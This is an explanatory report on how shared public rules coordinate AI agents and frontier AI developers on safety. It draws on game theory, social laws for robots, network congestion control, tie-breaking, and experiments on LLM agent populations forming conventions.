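# Simple shared rules for coordinating AI agents and AI developers on safety

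## What problem does a shared rule solve?

A shared rule is a short public instruction that several parties each apply for themselves, to facts they can observe, so that their actions fit together with nobody in command. Drivers follow one when they keep right. Such rules matter both for artificial intelligence (AI) agents and for the companies that develop AI. AI agents are programs that choose their own actions, often using a large language model, and once deployed they can meet agents built by other firms. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, compete with one another while each decides how much to give up for safety.

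Two invented cases illustrate the problem. In the first, two delivery robots from different manufacturers meet head-on in a hospital corridor one robot wide. One has to back out, but if both back out, or both push on, neither gets through. In the second, six developers each have a new model nearly ready and are considering whether to hold it back until it passes a safety test. Each knows that waiting costs money and that the other five may not wait.

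The robots could follow the rule "the northbound robot backs out", and the developers could follow the rule "no release before the model passes the test". Each rule has four parts.

| Part of the rule | Corridor | Six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: the observable fact that obliges a party to act | Another robot approaches in a narrow corridor | A model is ready and has not passed the test |
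| Action | The northbound robot backs out | The developer holds the model back |
| Who applies it | Each robot, from its own sensors | Each developer, to its own model |
| Who can check it | The other robot, at once | Outsiders, if the developer lets them see the result |

Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, distinguish rules, norms and shared strategies. A rule states who must do what under which conditions, and includes a sanction for not doing it, which they call the "or else". A norm has the "must" but no sanction. A shared strategy has neither, and only describes what everyone does in the given conditions. In this report, a shared rule can take any of these forms, and whether it needs a sanction depends on the situation it governs.

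The hospital could instead run both robots from one traffic computer that assigns the right of way. That is sensible when one firm owns the fleet, but with two firms, somebody has to own the computer, both robots have to follow its instructions, and the corridor may jam whenever the connection drops. The equivalent for the six developers would be a regulator or international body with power over all of them.

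The parties could instead bargain case by case. If the robots exchanged messages about whose delivery is more urgent, they would sometimes do better than under a fixed rule, which makes the robot with the blood sample back up just because it is heading north. But bargaining takes time at every meeting and gives each side a reason to exaggerate. It also requires a common language, so some convention has to be in place before anyone can negotiate the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) cites Bertrand Russell's remark that a parliament of speechless elders could hardly have met and agreed to call a cow a cow.

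### Three games

How much a rule achieves by itself depends on what a party gets by ignoring it. One table of made-up payoffs covers three standard cases from game theory. In each case, two parties choose between a first and a second option without seeing the other's choice. For the robots, the options are two rival rules, "northbound backs out" and "southbound backs out". For the developers, they are holding the model and releasing it. The table lists one party's payoffs, and the other party faces the same ones.

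| You choose | The other chooses | Coordination game | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| First | Second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | First | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Second | Second | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In every game, taking the first option together is worth 3 and taking it alone is worth nothing (top two rows). The games differ only in the payoffs from the second option.

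The robots are in a coordination game, in which each party does best by matching the other and there is more than one way to match. Say that the robot that drives straight on gains 4, the one that backs out gains 2, and both get 0 if they jam. A robot that travels in each direction half the time averages 3 a meeting under either rule, as long as the other robot follows the same one. Both ways of matching are equilibria, meaning that neither robot gains by changing its own choice alone. Each robot should follow whichever rule the other is more likely than not to follow, so even weak evidence of the other's rule is enough to choose by.

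Without a rule, each robot could choose at random, but the only stable way for both to do so is to push on two times in three, which earns each an average of 4/3 a meeting, compared with 3 under a shared rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an equivalent example of two diners who prefer different restaurants, in which letting one coin toss decide for both more than doubles each diner's expected payoff. A traffic light coordinates drivers in the same way. Compass direction can coordinate the robots in the corridor because both can read it and neither can dispute it. A robot that only travels north would prefer the opposite rule, but it would still rather back out than jam.

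People can sometimes coordinate without a rule. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not talk first. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. When he asked people to name heads or tails and offered a prize only if their answers matched, most named heads. Schelling called such an option a focal point. It stands out, so people who cannot talk expect one another to choose it. Grand Central works because the strangers share a background, not because it is a better meeting place than a library. Robots with different makers may not share a background. One design team may think it obvious that the robot that arrives later should give way, while another thinks the robot with the lighter load should. A published rule makes one option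 stand out to all of them when nothing else would.

Once a solution of this kind has taken hold, it becomes a convention, as the philosopher David Lewis defined the term in *Convention* (1969). A convention is a pattern of behavior in a situation that keeps recurring in some population. Everyone conforms to the pattern and expects everyone else to, and they have roughly the same preferences over the outcomes. Each prefers that everyone conform, provided that nearly everyone does. There is also another pattern that they would have wanted everyone to follow if nearly everyone followed it. Lewis also required all of this to be common knowledge among them. Driving on the right fits the definition, since driving on the left would work as well and no driver wants to be the exception. People who understand their own interests follow such a pattern without being policed.

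Everyone holding back a model is better than no one doing so, whereas everyone driving on the left works as well as everyone driving on the right. The developers may therefore be in an assurance game, in which each party wants to make a sacrifice for a good outcome if, and only if, it expects the others to make it too. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's that Skyrms (2001) used in *The Stag Hunt* as the model for social contracts in general. Hunters can bring down a stag together, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Both "all hunt stag" and "all hunt hare" are equilibria, but the first gives each hunter more food while the second carries no risk.

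In the table, holding together is worth 3 to each developer, perhaps because customers come to trust the whole industry's products, and releasing brings a safe 2 whatever the other does. Let p be the probability that the other holds. Holding is then worth 3p on average and releasing is worth 2, so holding is the better choice only when

3p > 2, that is, p > 2/3.

A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to hold or release expects a payoff of 1.5 from holding, so it releases. Skyrms makes the same point with slightly different payoffs, where a cautious hunter who has no idea what his partner will do goes after the hare. The hunter does so because he has no grounds for trust, not because he reasons badly or lacks goodwill.

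With six developers the demand for trust climbs steeply. Suppose that all six must hold for any of them to benefit, and that each of the other five holds with probability p, independently of the rest. Then holding is worth 3p⁵, and

3p⁵ > 2 requires p > (2/3)^(1/5) ≈ 0.92.

So each developer has to be about 92% sure that each rival will hold. If it is only 90% sure of each, the chance that all five hold is 59%, so it releases. David Hume described this difficulty in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. With these payoffs, each of Hume's thousand would have to be about 99.96% sure of each of the others.

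The calculation assumes that the benefit arrives only if all six hold. If any five are enough, the trust that each needs in each rival falls to about 77%, so a rule that works despite one holdout is far easier to get going. The calculation also assumes that the rivals' choices are independent. If all five instead depend on one event, such as whether a single public rule has taken hold, each needs only to be more than 2/3 sure of that event. That is an argument for one common rule over many separate understandings.

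In an assurance game, it is hard to move from the bad equilibrium to the good one. A developer that holds while the others release gets 0, so setting a good example hurts the developer that does it, and others may not follow. Skyrms reports that in standard models, where populations drift towards the strategy with the highest payoff, a group that starts near "all hunt hare" returns to it. He finds that a group can escape in models where individuals learn whom to hunt with, because stag hunters find one another, do well, and attract imitators. Agents that can pick their partners might benefit from this. It helps much less if a developer's payoff depends on all five rivals, including those it would not have picked.

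The third game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking the rule whatever the others do, though all are better off if all keep it. Suppose two developers get 3 each if both hold and 1 each if both release. If only one releases, it takes the other's customers and gets 5, while the other gets 0. Each developer then does better by releasing, whether its rival holds (5 instead of 3) or releases (1 instead of 0). The only equilibrium is for both to release, though both would be better off if both held. More trust makes the problem worse, even if the trust is complete, because a developer gains 2 by releasing if its rival holds and only 1 if its rival releases.

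Hammond's *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* describes the many-player version, in which an individual always does worse by obeying a rule, even the one that would maximise everyone's average payoff. Hammond considers an exception for players who act as if their own choice affected how others are disposed to choose, though they do not believe that it causes anything. Such players can sustain cooperation, but standard game theory excludes them. For all other players, announcing a rule does not change the payoffs.

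### Why it matters which game the parties are in

In the coordination game, announcing a rule can be enough to get it adopted. Once a robot's engineers have reason to think the other firm has adopted "northbound backs out", they want to adopt it too. A penalty for breaking the rule would add little, since a robot that breaks it already ends up stuck in the corridor.

In an assurance game, the parties already want the good outcome but need more confidence in one another. Evidence that a rival has started testing can provide some of that confidence, and so can a pledge that binds nobody until enough parties have signed. A promise alone is weaker evidence, because a developer that plans to release may also have a motive to promise that it will hold. It has that motive if releasing pays off slightly more when its rival holds than when its rival also releases, as Skyrms allows in a common variant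 of the game.

Solving the prisoner's dilemma requires consequences for releasing. With the payoffs above, if releasing always brings a penalty of more than 2, holding is the better choice whatever the rival does. The penalty might be a fine, a lost contract or, if the parties interact repeatedly, the other side's refusal to cooperate next time. A penalty of 1.5 would not be enough, because a developer whose rival holds would still get 3.5 by releasing, compared with 3 by holding.

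It is often impossible to tell from developers' behavior which game they are playing. Developers release in a prisoner's dilemma, but they also release in an assurance game if they distrust each other. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were certain that all its rivals would hold, and that certainty is hard to arrange. Asking developers is not much better, because those in a prisoner's dilemma also have reason to claim that they would hold if the others did. So racing alone does not show that developers need to be coerced, and warm statements do not show that they only need to be reassured.

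The six developers may also have different payoffs. Five may have assurance payoffs while the sixth, perhaps because it is far behind and has little reputation to lose, gains most by releasing while the others wait. If the benefit requires all six to comply, the sixth can make the rule fail however much the other five trust one another. In that case, consequences for the sixth if it releases would reassure the others most.

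### Why the rule has to be public

In the first two games, a party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, and their choices depend on what they expect of it. Schelling illustrated this with a couple who lose each other in a department store. The husband has to work out where his wife will think that he will think of going, not just where she would naturally go. Robots do not reason like this unless someone programs them to, but the engineers who choose a robot's rule face the same problem.

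The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes common knowledge from mutual knowledge. Mutual knowledge requires only that everyone knows something, while common knowledge also requires that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Geurts (2024) gives an example in which Betty e-mails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately e-mails Barney the same news. Both men know, but neither knows that the other does. If she had sent one message to both, they could have made plans based on it.

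A public announcement can change what people do even when it tells them nothing new about the world. Suppose two diners at a barbecue both have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so each already knows that at least one face is messy. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Neither moves at the first ring. Both wipe their faces at the second, because each has realized that if their own face were clean, the other diner would have seen no sauce, concluded that they were the messy one, and wiped their face at the first ring.

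*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) is the classic demonstration that private messages are a poor substitute for a public announcement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, two friends want to eat wherever their favourite chef is cooking. He is at restaurant A with probability 0.51 and at restaurant B with probability 0.49, and only the first friend learns which. Meeting where he is cooking is worth 2 to each. A friend who goes to A alone gets 0, but one who goes to B alone loses 4. When the chef is at B, going there is worthwhile only for a friend who is more than 2/3 sure that the other will go too, which makes this the assurance game again, with the same threshold.

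On B days the first friend's computer e-mails the news to the second friend's. The second computer automatically confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has the same small chance of being lost. If the second friend receives nothing, they should go to A, because an A day is more likely than a lost e-mail on a B day. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets out, the first has probability 0.51 and the second has probability 0.49 times the small chance of loss.

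Suppose it is a B day and the first friend has received no confirmation. Either her message or the reply was lost. A lost message is slightly more likely, because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived. So the chance that her friend knows about B is below one half, well short of the 2/3 she needs to choose B, and she goes to A. The second friend faces the same odds about whether her own confirmation arrived, so she goes to A too. The same reasoning applies to each later confirmation, so both friends go to A however many get through, just as they would if nobody had written.

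Rubinstein himself thought that this result clashes with how we would expect real people to behave, since they would surely go to B after a few confirmations, let alone seventeen. The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that the result depends on the friends being certain of each other's perfect rationality; if one of them thinks it likely enough that the other will go to B regardless, a few messages suffice. *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?* (Binmore, 2008) questions Lewis's requirement itself, since almost nothing can become common knowledge in a large society under the formal definition. Game theorists have a weaker notion, common p-belief, in which everyone believes something with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. A published rule can probably create at most common p-belief among companies, because someone may always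 have missed the announcement.

Public rules still have the advantage under the weaker standard, because one unreliable broadcast can work better than a long exchange of very reliable private messages. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) replaces the chain of confirmations with a mediator who informs both players on the same footing. The players can then coordinate on the risky option, provided that messages fail rarely enough. With the restaurant payoffs, and if the mediator's two messages fail independently, each must fail less than one time in three.

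Coordination also depends on which people share information with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Michael Chwe in which four people will each join a revolt only if at least three take part, including themselves. If they are arranged in a square, each knows that both neighbours are willing but knows nothing about the person opposite. Everyone then knows of three willing people, yet nobody revolts. The first person knows that the second is willing, but the second knows nothing about the fourth, and for all the first knows, the third would never join. In that case the second would know of only two willing people and stay home. The first can't rule this out, so the first stays home. If three of the four can all talk to one another instead, those three revolt.

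If developers sound each other out in two-way calls, each may privately know that enough rivals are willing to act, yet none may do so. Meetings of some of the six developers at a time may not solve this either. *Faulty Communication*, which works through variations on Rubinstein's game, finds that coordination can fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once.

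## How can local rules coordinate many agents with nobody in charge?

A building full of robots can jam in many places at once. Around 1990, a Stanford project planned to put about a hundred mobile robots into a new building and let members of the department program their own. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) used this plan to argue for social laws, which are restrictions that all the programmers accept before their robots meet. Social laws are a middle way between constant negotiation and a single programmer for the whole fleet, who would have to revise every robot whenever one joined or left. Each programmer gives up some plans, such as driving on the left, and in return can count on the other robots to follow the same law.

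### Laws fixed in advance

Shoham and Tennenholtz tested the idea on an n-by-n grid, like the aisles of a warehouse. At each step, a robot stays put or moves to a neighbouring square, and two robots collide if they are on the same square. Robots receive destinations at random times.

The first law is for robots that cannot sense one another. They all move without stopping around a single loop that passes through every square. Because they move at the same speed, they stay the same distance apart along the loop and never collide. Each robot passes its destination within one lap. But on a 100 by 100 grid a lap takes 10,000 steps, so a robot whose destination is the square just behind it has to travel 9,999 steps.

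Robots that can sense their immediate neighbours can do much better. Telling each robot to give way to the one on its right fails, because four robots that reach a crossroads together would all wait forever. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead laid a network of one-way main roads over the grid, with neighbouring roads running in opposite directions. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column goes first. A robot may change direction only a few times before it leaves the main roads. It then uses a set entrance to the block containing its destination and follows a set route that keeps it clear of other robots.

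If the robots are few relative to the width of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n steps under this law. A trip of n steps therefore takes about three times as long as it would for a robot alone. Most of the delay is a compulsory wait inside the block, when the robot can switch off its engine. If robots can restart easily after a stop, the designers can drop the wait, which removes nearly all of the delay. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that quick acceleration might help a fleet more than a sophisticated communication scheme.

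Formally, a social law is a list of actions, each paired with a condition under which no agent may take it. In the corridor, the action is driving forward and the condition is that the robot is heading north with another robot in front of it. Preventing collisions is not enough to make a law good, since a ban on all movement would do that. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if it also leaves every agent able to reach its goals. They define this using "focal states", the situations an agent may need to get to or leave from, such as standing at a loading bay. Under a useful law, an agent in any focal state has a permitted plan that is certain to bring it to any other focal state, whatever the other agents do, as long as they obey the law.

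Each extra ban makes agents more predictable to one another but leaves each of them fewer options. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) therefore proposes choosing a useful law with as few constraints as possible, so that agents have the most room to adapt when their goals or abilities change.

Finding a useful law automatically can be very hard. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means a computer can check a proposed law quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because bans interact. One step of a journey may be safe only if nobody may take a certain action, while a later step requires that action. The designer may then have to search through combinations of bans, and 50 possible bans give about a quadrillion combinations.

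The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because a designer has to find the law only once and people can often write a good one by hand. For example, anyone can see the point of keeping to the right without simulating every journey. Finding a law also becomes manageable when an agent's state splits into separate parts, such as its position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part.

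A bigger limitation is that the theory assumes that agents obey the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open what would happen if some agents broke the law, and Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when every agent has a different designer, it may be irrational for an agent to follow some laws. This matters little in the corridor, because a robot that breaks the rule gets stuck. "No release before the model passes the test" also has the form of a social law, but it is uncertain whether developers would obey it.

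### Adjusting to a shared signal

A fixed law suits corridors because their layout doesn't change, but traffic on a computer network changes from moment to moment. A law that gave each sender a fixed share would waste capacity when few were sending and overload the network when many were. Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, studied rules under which each sender keeps adjusting its own rate.

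When traffic on a network link approaches capacity, queues build up and delays grow. If traffic keeps rising, the network starts to lose packets, the small units in which data travels, and the amount that gets through can drop sharply. To keep traffic below that point, equipment on the link compares the total load with a target and marks passing packets with a single bit that means either "overloaded" or "room to spare". All senders receive the same bit, but they do not know the link's capacity, how many others are using it or how fast the others are sending.

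Chiu and Jain recommended that each sender add a fixed amount to its rate when the link has room and multiply its rate by a fixed fraction when it doesn't. Halving is the simplest case. Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 100 units, one sending 80 and the other 10, and each adds 5 a round. After one round they send 85 and 15, which just fills the link. After two they send 90 and 20, which overloads it, so both halve, to 45 and 10. They then start adding again, and the fifth round overloads the link.

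| Overload | Rates before halving | Gap | Rates after halving | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 and 20 | 70 | 45 and 10 | 35 |
| 2 | 70 and 35 | 35 | 35 and 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 60 and 42.5 | 17.5 | 30 and 21.3 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 55 and 46.3 | 8.8 | 27.5 and 23.1 | 4.4 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap between them unchanged, and halving both rates halves the gap. So the shares converge, even though neither sender has access to the other's rate.

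Chiu and Jain tracked the same convergence with a relative measure of fairness. For two senders with rates x and y it is

(x + y)² / 2(x² + y²),

which is 1 when the rates are equal and 1/2 when one sender has everything. It starts at 0.62 in the example, rises to 0.71 as the senders climb to 90 and 20, and stays there when they halve, because 45 and 10 are in the same proportion. By the second overload it is 0.90. On this measure the progress comes from adding, since the same 5 units are a large increase for the small sender and a small one for the large sender.

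Other simple rules do not work as well. If the senders subtracted a fixed amount at each overload, the gap would stay at 70. If they both raised and cut their rates by a percentage, the larger would always send eight times as much as the smaller. Chiu and Jain proved that, among linear rules that use only the shared bit, a rule must cut rates proportionally and include a fixed amount in each increase to be sure of reaching both full use and equal shares.

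Because both senders halve their rates at each overload, the total swings between about 50 and 100 once their shares are nearly equal, leaving a quarter of the link idle on average. If each sender cut its rate by only an eighth, the link would stay fuller, but each cut would close only an eighth of the gap between their rates. Delayed signals make overloads larger. If the first overload signal took four more rounds to arrive and the senders kept increasing their rates meanwhile, the load would reach 150 before either of them cut. Chiu and Jain's analysis assumes that all senders receive the signal together and respond before the next one goes out, and they warn that convergence is no longer guaranteed when the delays differ greatly.

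They also assume that the senders cooperate. Suppose the sender that started at 10 never halves its rate. It adds 5 when there is room and otherwise holds steady. At the first overload, the obedient sender drops from 90 to 45 while the other stays at 20. They overload the link again at 65 and 40, and then at 47.5 and 55, with the disobedient sender now ahead. Eventually the disobedient sender reaches 100 and fills the link alone. From then on, anything the obedient sender transmits causes an overload, so it keeps halving its rate until it is sending almost nothing.

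If neither sender ever halves its rate, the link stays overloaded. If the link still delivers some traffic but loses a great deal, the senders are in a prisoner's dilemma. The shared bit cannot solve it, because every sender receives the same bit and it doesn't identify who is causing the overload. Chiu and Jain mention an extension in which the network monitors individual senders and signals only some of them to slow down, but a sender that ignored the shared bit can also ignore this signal.

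### Breaking ties

The senders succeed by all doing the same thing, but two robots in a corridor have to do different things, which is harder if they are identical. If both run the same program with no random element, see mirror images of the same scene and act at the same moment, they will back out together or push on together for ever, because such a program always gives the same output for the same input.

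Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved a general version of this using the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in computer science. Philosophers sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat. If they all pick up their left chopstick and wait for the right one, nobody ever eats. Lehmann and Rabin asked whether any program could always prevent this if the philosophers are identical, start in the same state, and have no central coordinator and no way to talk to one another.

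No program without randomness can guarantee that any philosopher eats if they all follow it and start in the same situation. Suppose they take turns round the table, one small action each. They will then all be in the same situation after every round. So if one were eating at the end of a round, all of them would be, which is impossible because neighbours share a chopstick.

A coin toss solves the problem. Each hungry philosopher chooses the left or right chopstick at random, waits until it is free and picks it up. If the other chopstick is free, the philosopher takes it and eats. If not, the philosopher puts the first one down and tosses again. Eventually two neighbours make different choices, and Lehmann and Rabin proved that with probability one the philosophers never get stuck permanently. A particular philosopher may still starve while the others eat, and Lehmann and Rabin needed a more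 elaborate program to prevent that.

Random back-off applies the same idea to the corridor. Both robots reverse out, and each waits a random whole number of seconds from one to eight before trying again. They choose the same number one time in eight, and do so three times in a row one time in 512. Ties become more frequent with more robots, but if each robot doubles its range of waiting times after every failed attempt, they can adapt without counting one another.

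Randomness works best when a shared rule uses it to assign roles. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) ranked identical agents by having each draw a random number and show it to the others. In a game that two agents win only by choosing different actions, agents with the ranking always won, while agents without it won about half the time, as expected by chance. When Patil and colleagues replaced the ranking with unstructured noise in a simulated battle, the team won no games.

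Two agents can skip the lottery if they already differ in a way both can see, as the corridor robots do in their direction of travel. In some animals' territorial disputes, the owner fights and the intruder retreats, even when the two are equally strong. "Whoever arrived first goes first" and "give way to the right" work the same way. The difference has to single out one of the parties. Giving way to the right settles the order for two robots at a crossroads but not for four, because each of the four has another on its right, and arrival time fails when two arrive together. That is why Shoham and Tennenholtz's law has a second tie-breaker, which favours columns over rows.

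Language-model agents have the same problem. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, included a narrow tunnel among their tests for such agents and noted that tie-breaking problems have already occurred with Waymo's self-driving cars. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model tend to do well in games where they have to make the same choice, but also tend to make the same choice in games where they have to choose differently.

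In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) seated five copies of one language model at the philosophers' table and had them act simultaneously. The table deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for agents that acted at random. They then gave the Gemini agents one extra paragraph of instructions. In one version, each agent sometimes waited a turn or two before grabbing. In another, agents in even-numbered seats reached right first and those in odd-numbered seats reached left. Neither version produced a deadlock in 20 runs. The agents together ate about 0.73 meals a turn under the seat rule, compared with 0.28 under random waiting.

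One round of messages before each move barely helped, with 87% of runs still deadlocking, but three rounds eliminated the deadlocks. Presumably agents that all announce their plans at once need more rounds to settle who will give way. The samples are small, so the true deadlock rate under either instruction could be as high as 16%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested the instructions only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed.

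Giving agents different labels may not be enough to coordinate them. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents, set to choose without randomness, had to pick different targets. They never succeeded, even when one was publicly labeled "leader" and the other "follower". The results may differ from those for the seat rule because that rule told each agent what to do in its seat, while the labels left both agents to guess which target a leader takes. The tasks also differed, though.

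### What release decisions lack

The successful rules owe a good deal to the situations in which they operate. Every party sees the signal it needs, whether that is a robot in the next square or a bit on a packet. Obeying causes little delay, since a robot loses only a few seconds and a sender that halves its rate is soon back to full speed. Failures are also visible almost immediately, and everyone gets another try. AI agents that share a server, a road or a warehouse will often work under similar conditions.

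Six developers with models nearly ready have no equivalent of the overload bit, because nobody measures the total risk they are creating or has settled how much would be too much. Each developer knows its own test results but learns a rival's only if the rival publishes them, which may be after the release. Holding back is also expensive, because customers lost during a three-month wait may never return.

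Feedback is also slow. The two senders needed 17 increases and 4 cuts to come within 5 units of each other. At one adjustment per quarterly release, that would take more than five years. Harm from a model may appear long after its release, or nobody may trace it to that model. Mistakes can also be permanent. While a sender can retransmit a lost packet, a developer cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) after publishing them.

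It is also harder to get developers to follow a rule. Network engineers build the halving rule into software, which applies it automatically. A developer has to decide again at each release, when it is obvious what it would lose by waiting. One that never waits may gain while the others lose, as the sender that never halved did. Tie-breaking helps little because the developers all need to do the same thing.

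The developers have an advantage over the senders because they are few and know one another by name. A sender on a crowded link cannot tell who refused to slow down, but six companies can see which of them has released a model. They can also open their test results to outsiders or sign contracts that penalize an early release.

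## Can language-model agents settle on a common rule?

Agents built on large language models (LLM agents) can sometimes settle on a common rule without a person writing it, by looking back over earlier encounters and copying what worked. Agents that meet repeatedly do this quite readily in simple games, though the rule they settle on can surprise their designers. Agents that have never met are much worse at coordinating, but a short text that all their developers adopt can help.

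### Agents that meet repeatedly

Researchers usually study this question with the naming game. Two randomly chosen members of a population each pick a name without seeing the other's pick, and both score if the names match. Nobody sees the whole population or scores for general agreement, so a common name can emerge only as a by-product of many pairs trying to match.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the game with groups of 24 LLM agents, all using the same model. In each encounter, two agents each chose one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters and was told to maximize its own score. The instructions described a long game against a single "Player 2" and did not mention the group.

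Early encounters mostly failed, as one would expect when two agents pick at random from ten letters. Several letters then became more common until one overtook the others and replaced them. Groups using three of the four models agreed on one letter by about round 15, while those using the fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement in about as many rounds, and groups choosing from all 26 letters reached agreement too.

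The agents settled on a common rule by following a simple habit that nobody had given them. When Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to two letters, agents running on Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Two agents that only met each other would do badly with this habit at first, since after a mismatch both would switch and mismatch again. This is less of a problem in a group, because an agent's next partner is usually someone else.

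All four models are old. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024. The agents also had to name their letter before giving any reason, so the results are weak evidence about newer models that reason at length before they answer.

#### A bias that no single agent has

Some letters won far more often than others, even though the letters are interchangeable. Agents that could choose from the whole alphabet preferred A from their first move, which explains why their groups settled on A. The results are harder to explain when agents could choose only Q or M. Agents with no memory of earlier encounters chose each letter about half the time, and none of the four models showed a statistically detectable preference. Yet groups running on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 groups did so in 36 of 40. Claude groups settled on M in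 26 of 40, but a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how agents respond to their first few encounters. The table shows how Llama 3.1 agents chose in their third encounter, given what had happened in the first two. Each row describes one such history, in which "this letter" can be either of the two letters.

| The agent's first two encounters | Picks M next, if "this letter" is M | Picks Q next, if "this letter" is Q |
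|---|---|---|
| Matched on this letter twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Missed with the other letter, then matched on this one | 100% | 99.6% |
| Matched on the other letter, then missed against this one | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Missed with this letter, switched, then missed against this one | 84.8% | 45.1% |

The agents favor M in every row; if they treated the letters alike, the two columns would be the same. The gap is widest after two misses, when an agent has the least to guide its choice. Averaged over these histories, agents choose M 56.3% of the time in their third encounter, compared with 50.8% in the first and 48.7% in the second. From then on, M's lead is self-reinforcing, because agents meet M more often, match on it more often and so keep choosing it.

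The order of the letters cannot explain this, because Ashery and colleagues shuffled it for every choice. The bias also appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions, so that training is not its only source. This version chose evenly between two random strings at first, but by its second encounter it picked one of them 63% of the time. The strength of the bias varies with the names. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, F won only 24 of 40 runs.

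A developer that tests one agent and finds no preference therefore cannot predict what a large group of such agents will settle on. This is harmless when the agents are choosing between letters, but it would matter if they were choosing between a careful and a careless way of handling customers' data. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test groups of agents as well as individual ones. Their experiment shows how a group can acquire a bias, but not how large the effect would be when the options differ in substance.

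#### How many dissenters it takes

A small group that always makes the same choice, called a committed minority, can also overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter, then added agents that always played the other letter to find the smallest number that could switch the whole group to that letter.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
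|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The Llama 3.1 groups switched from Q to M without any dissenters. The highest threshold, 67%, is a majority. Similar experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25%, close to the figure for Claude. For the other three models, the letter that tends to win when a group starts fresh is also harder to replace.

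The models are difficult to compare because the Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters rather than five, and Ashery and colleagues ran each Llama 3 condition three times, compared with ten for the other models. A shorter memory probably makes a group easier to convert, because an agent forgets the old letter after fewer encounters with dissenters.

A few stubborn robots could help a hospital spread a better corridor rule or an attacker spread a worse one. This would work only if the other robots learned their rule from experience, as these agents did. A robot with "northbound backs out" fixed in its software would not copy a stubborn robot, so its maker would have to update it if the rule turned out to be bad.

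#### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In Ashery and colleagues' experiment, any two agents could meet, but agents in practical use will often deal with the same few partners. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents on each of eight networks in which every agent had three neighbours. The agents remembered their last two, five or ten encounters. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran each combination of network and memory length 18 times, for 432 runs, with ten letters to choose from and the same payoffs as before. Each run lasted 1,600 encounters, or about 200 per agent. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, and answered with only a letter.

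Four of the networks are spread out, so any agent can reach any other in a few steps. The other four have tighter clusters or longer paths between agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call these "centralized", but no agent is in charge of them, so "clustered" is less confusing.

| Network | Encounters remembered | Pairs that match at the end | Encounters before the group settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
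| Spread out | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Clustered | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Clustered | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

A group has settled when the number of letters in use stays close to its final level, which may be more than one. Clustered groups with long memories settled fastest, but they settled into lasting disagreement. On both kinds of network, longer memories left more letters in use, and clustered groups kept more letters than spread-out ones. A spread-out network with short memories was best for reaching a single convention.

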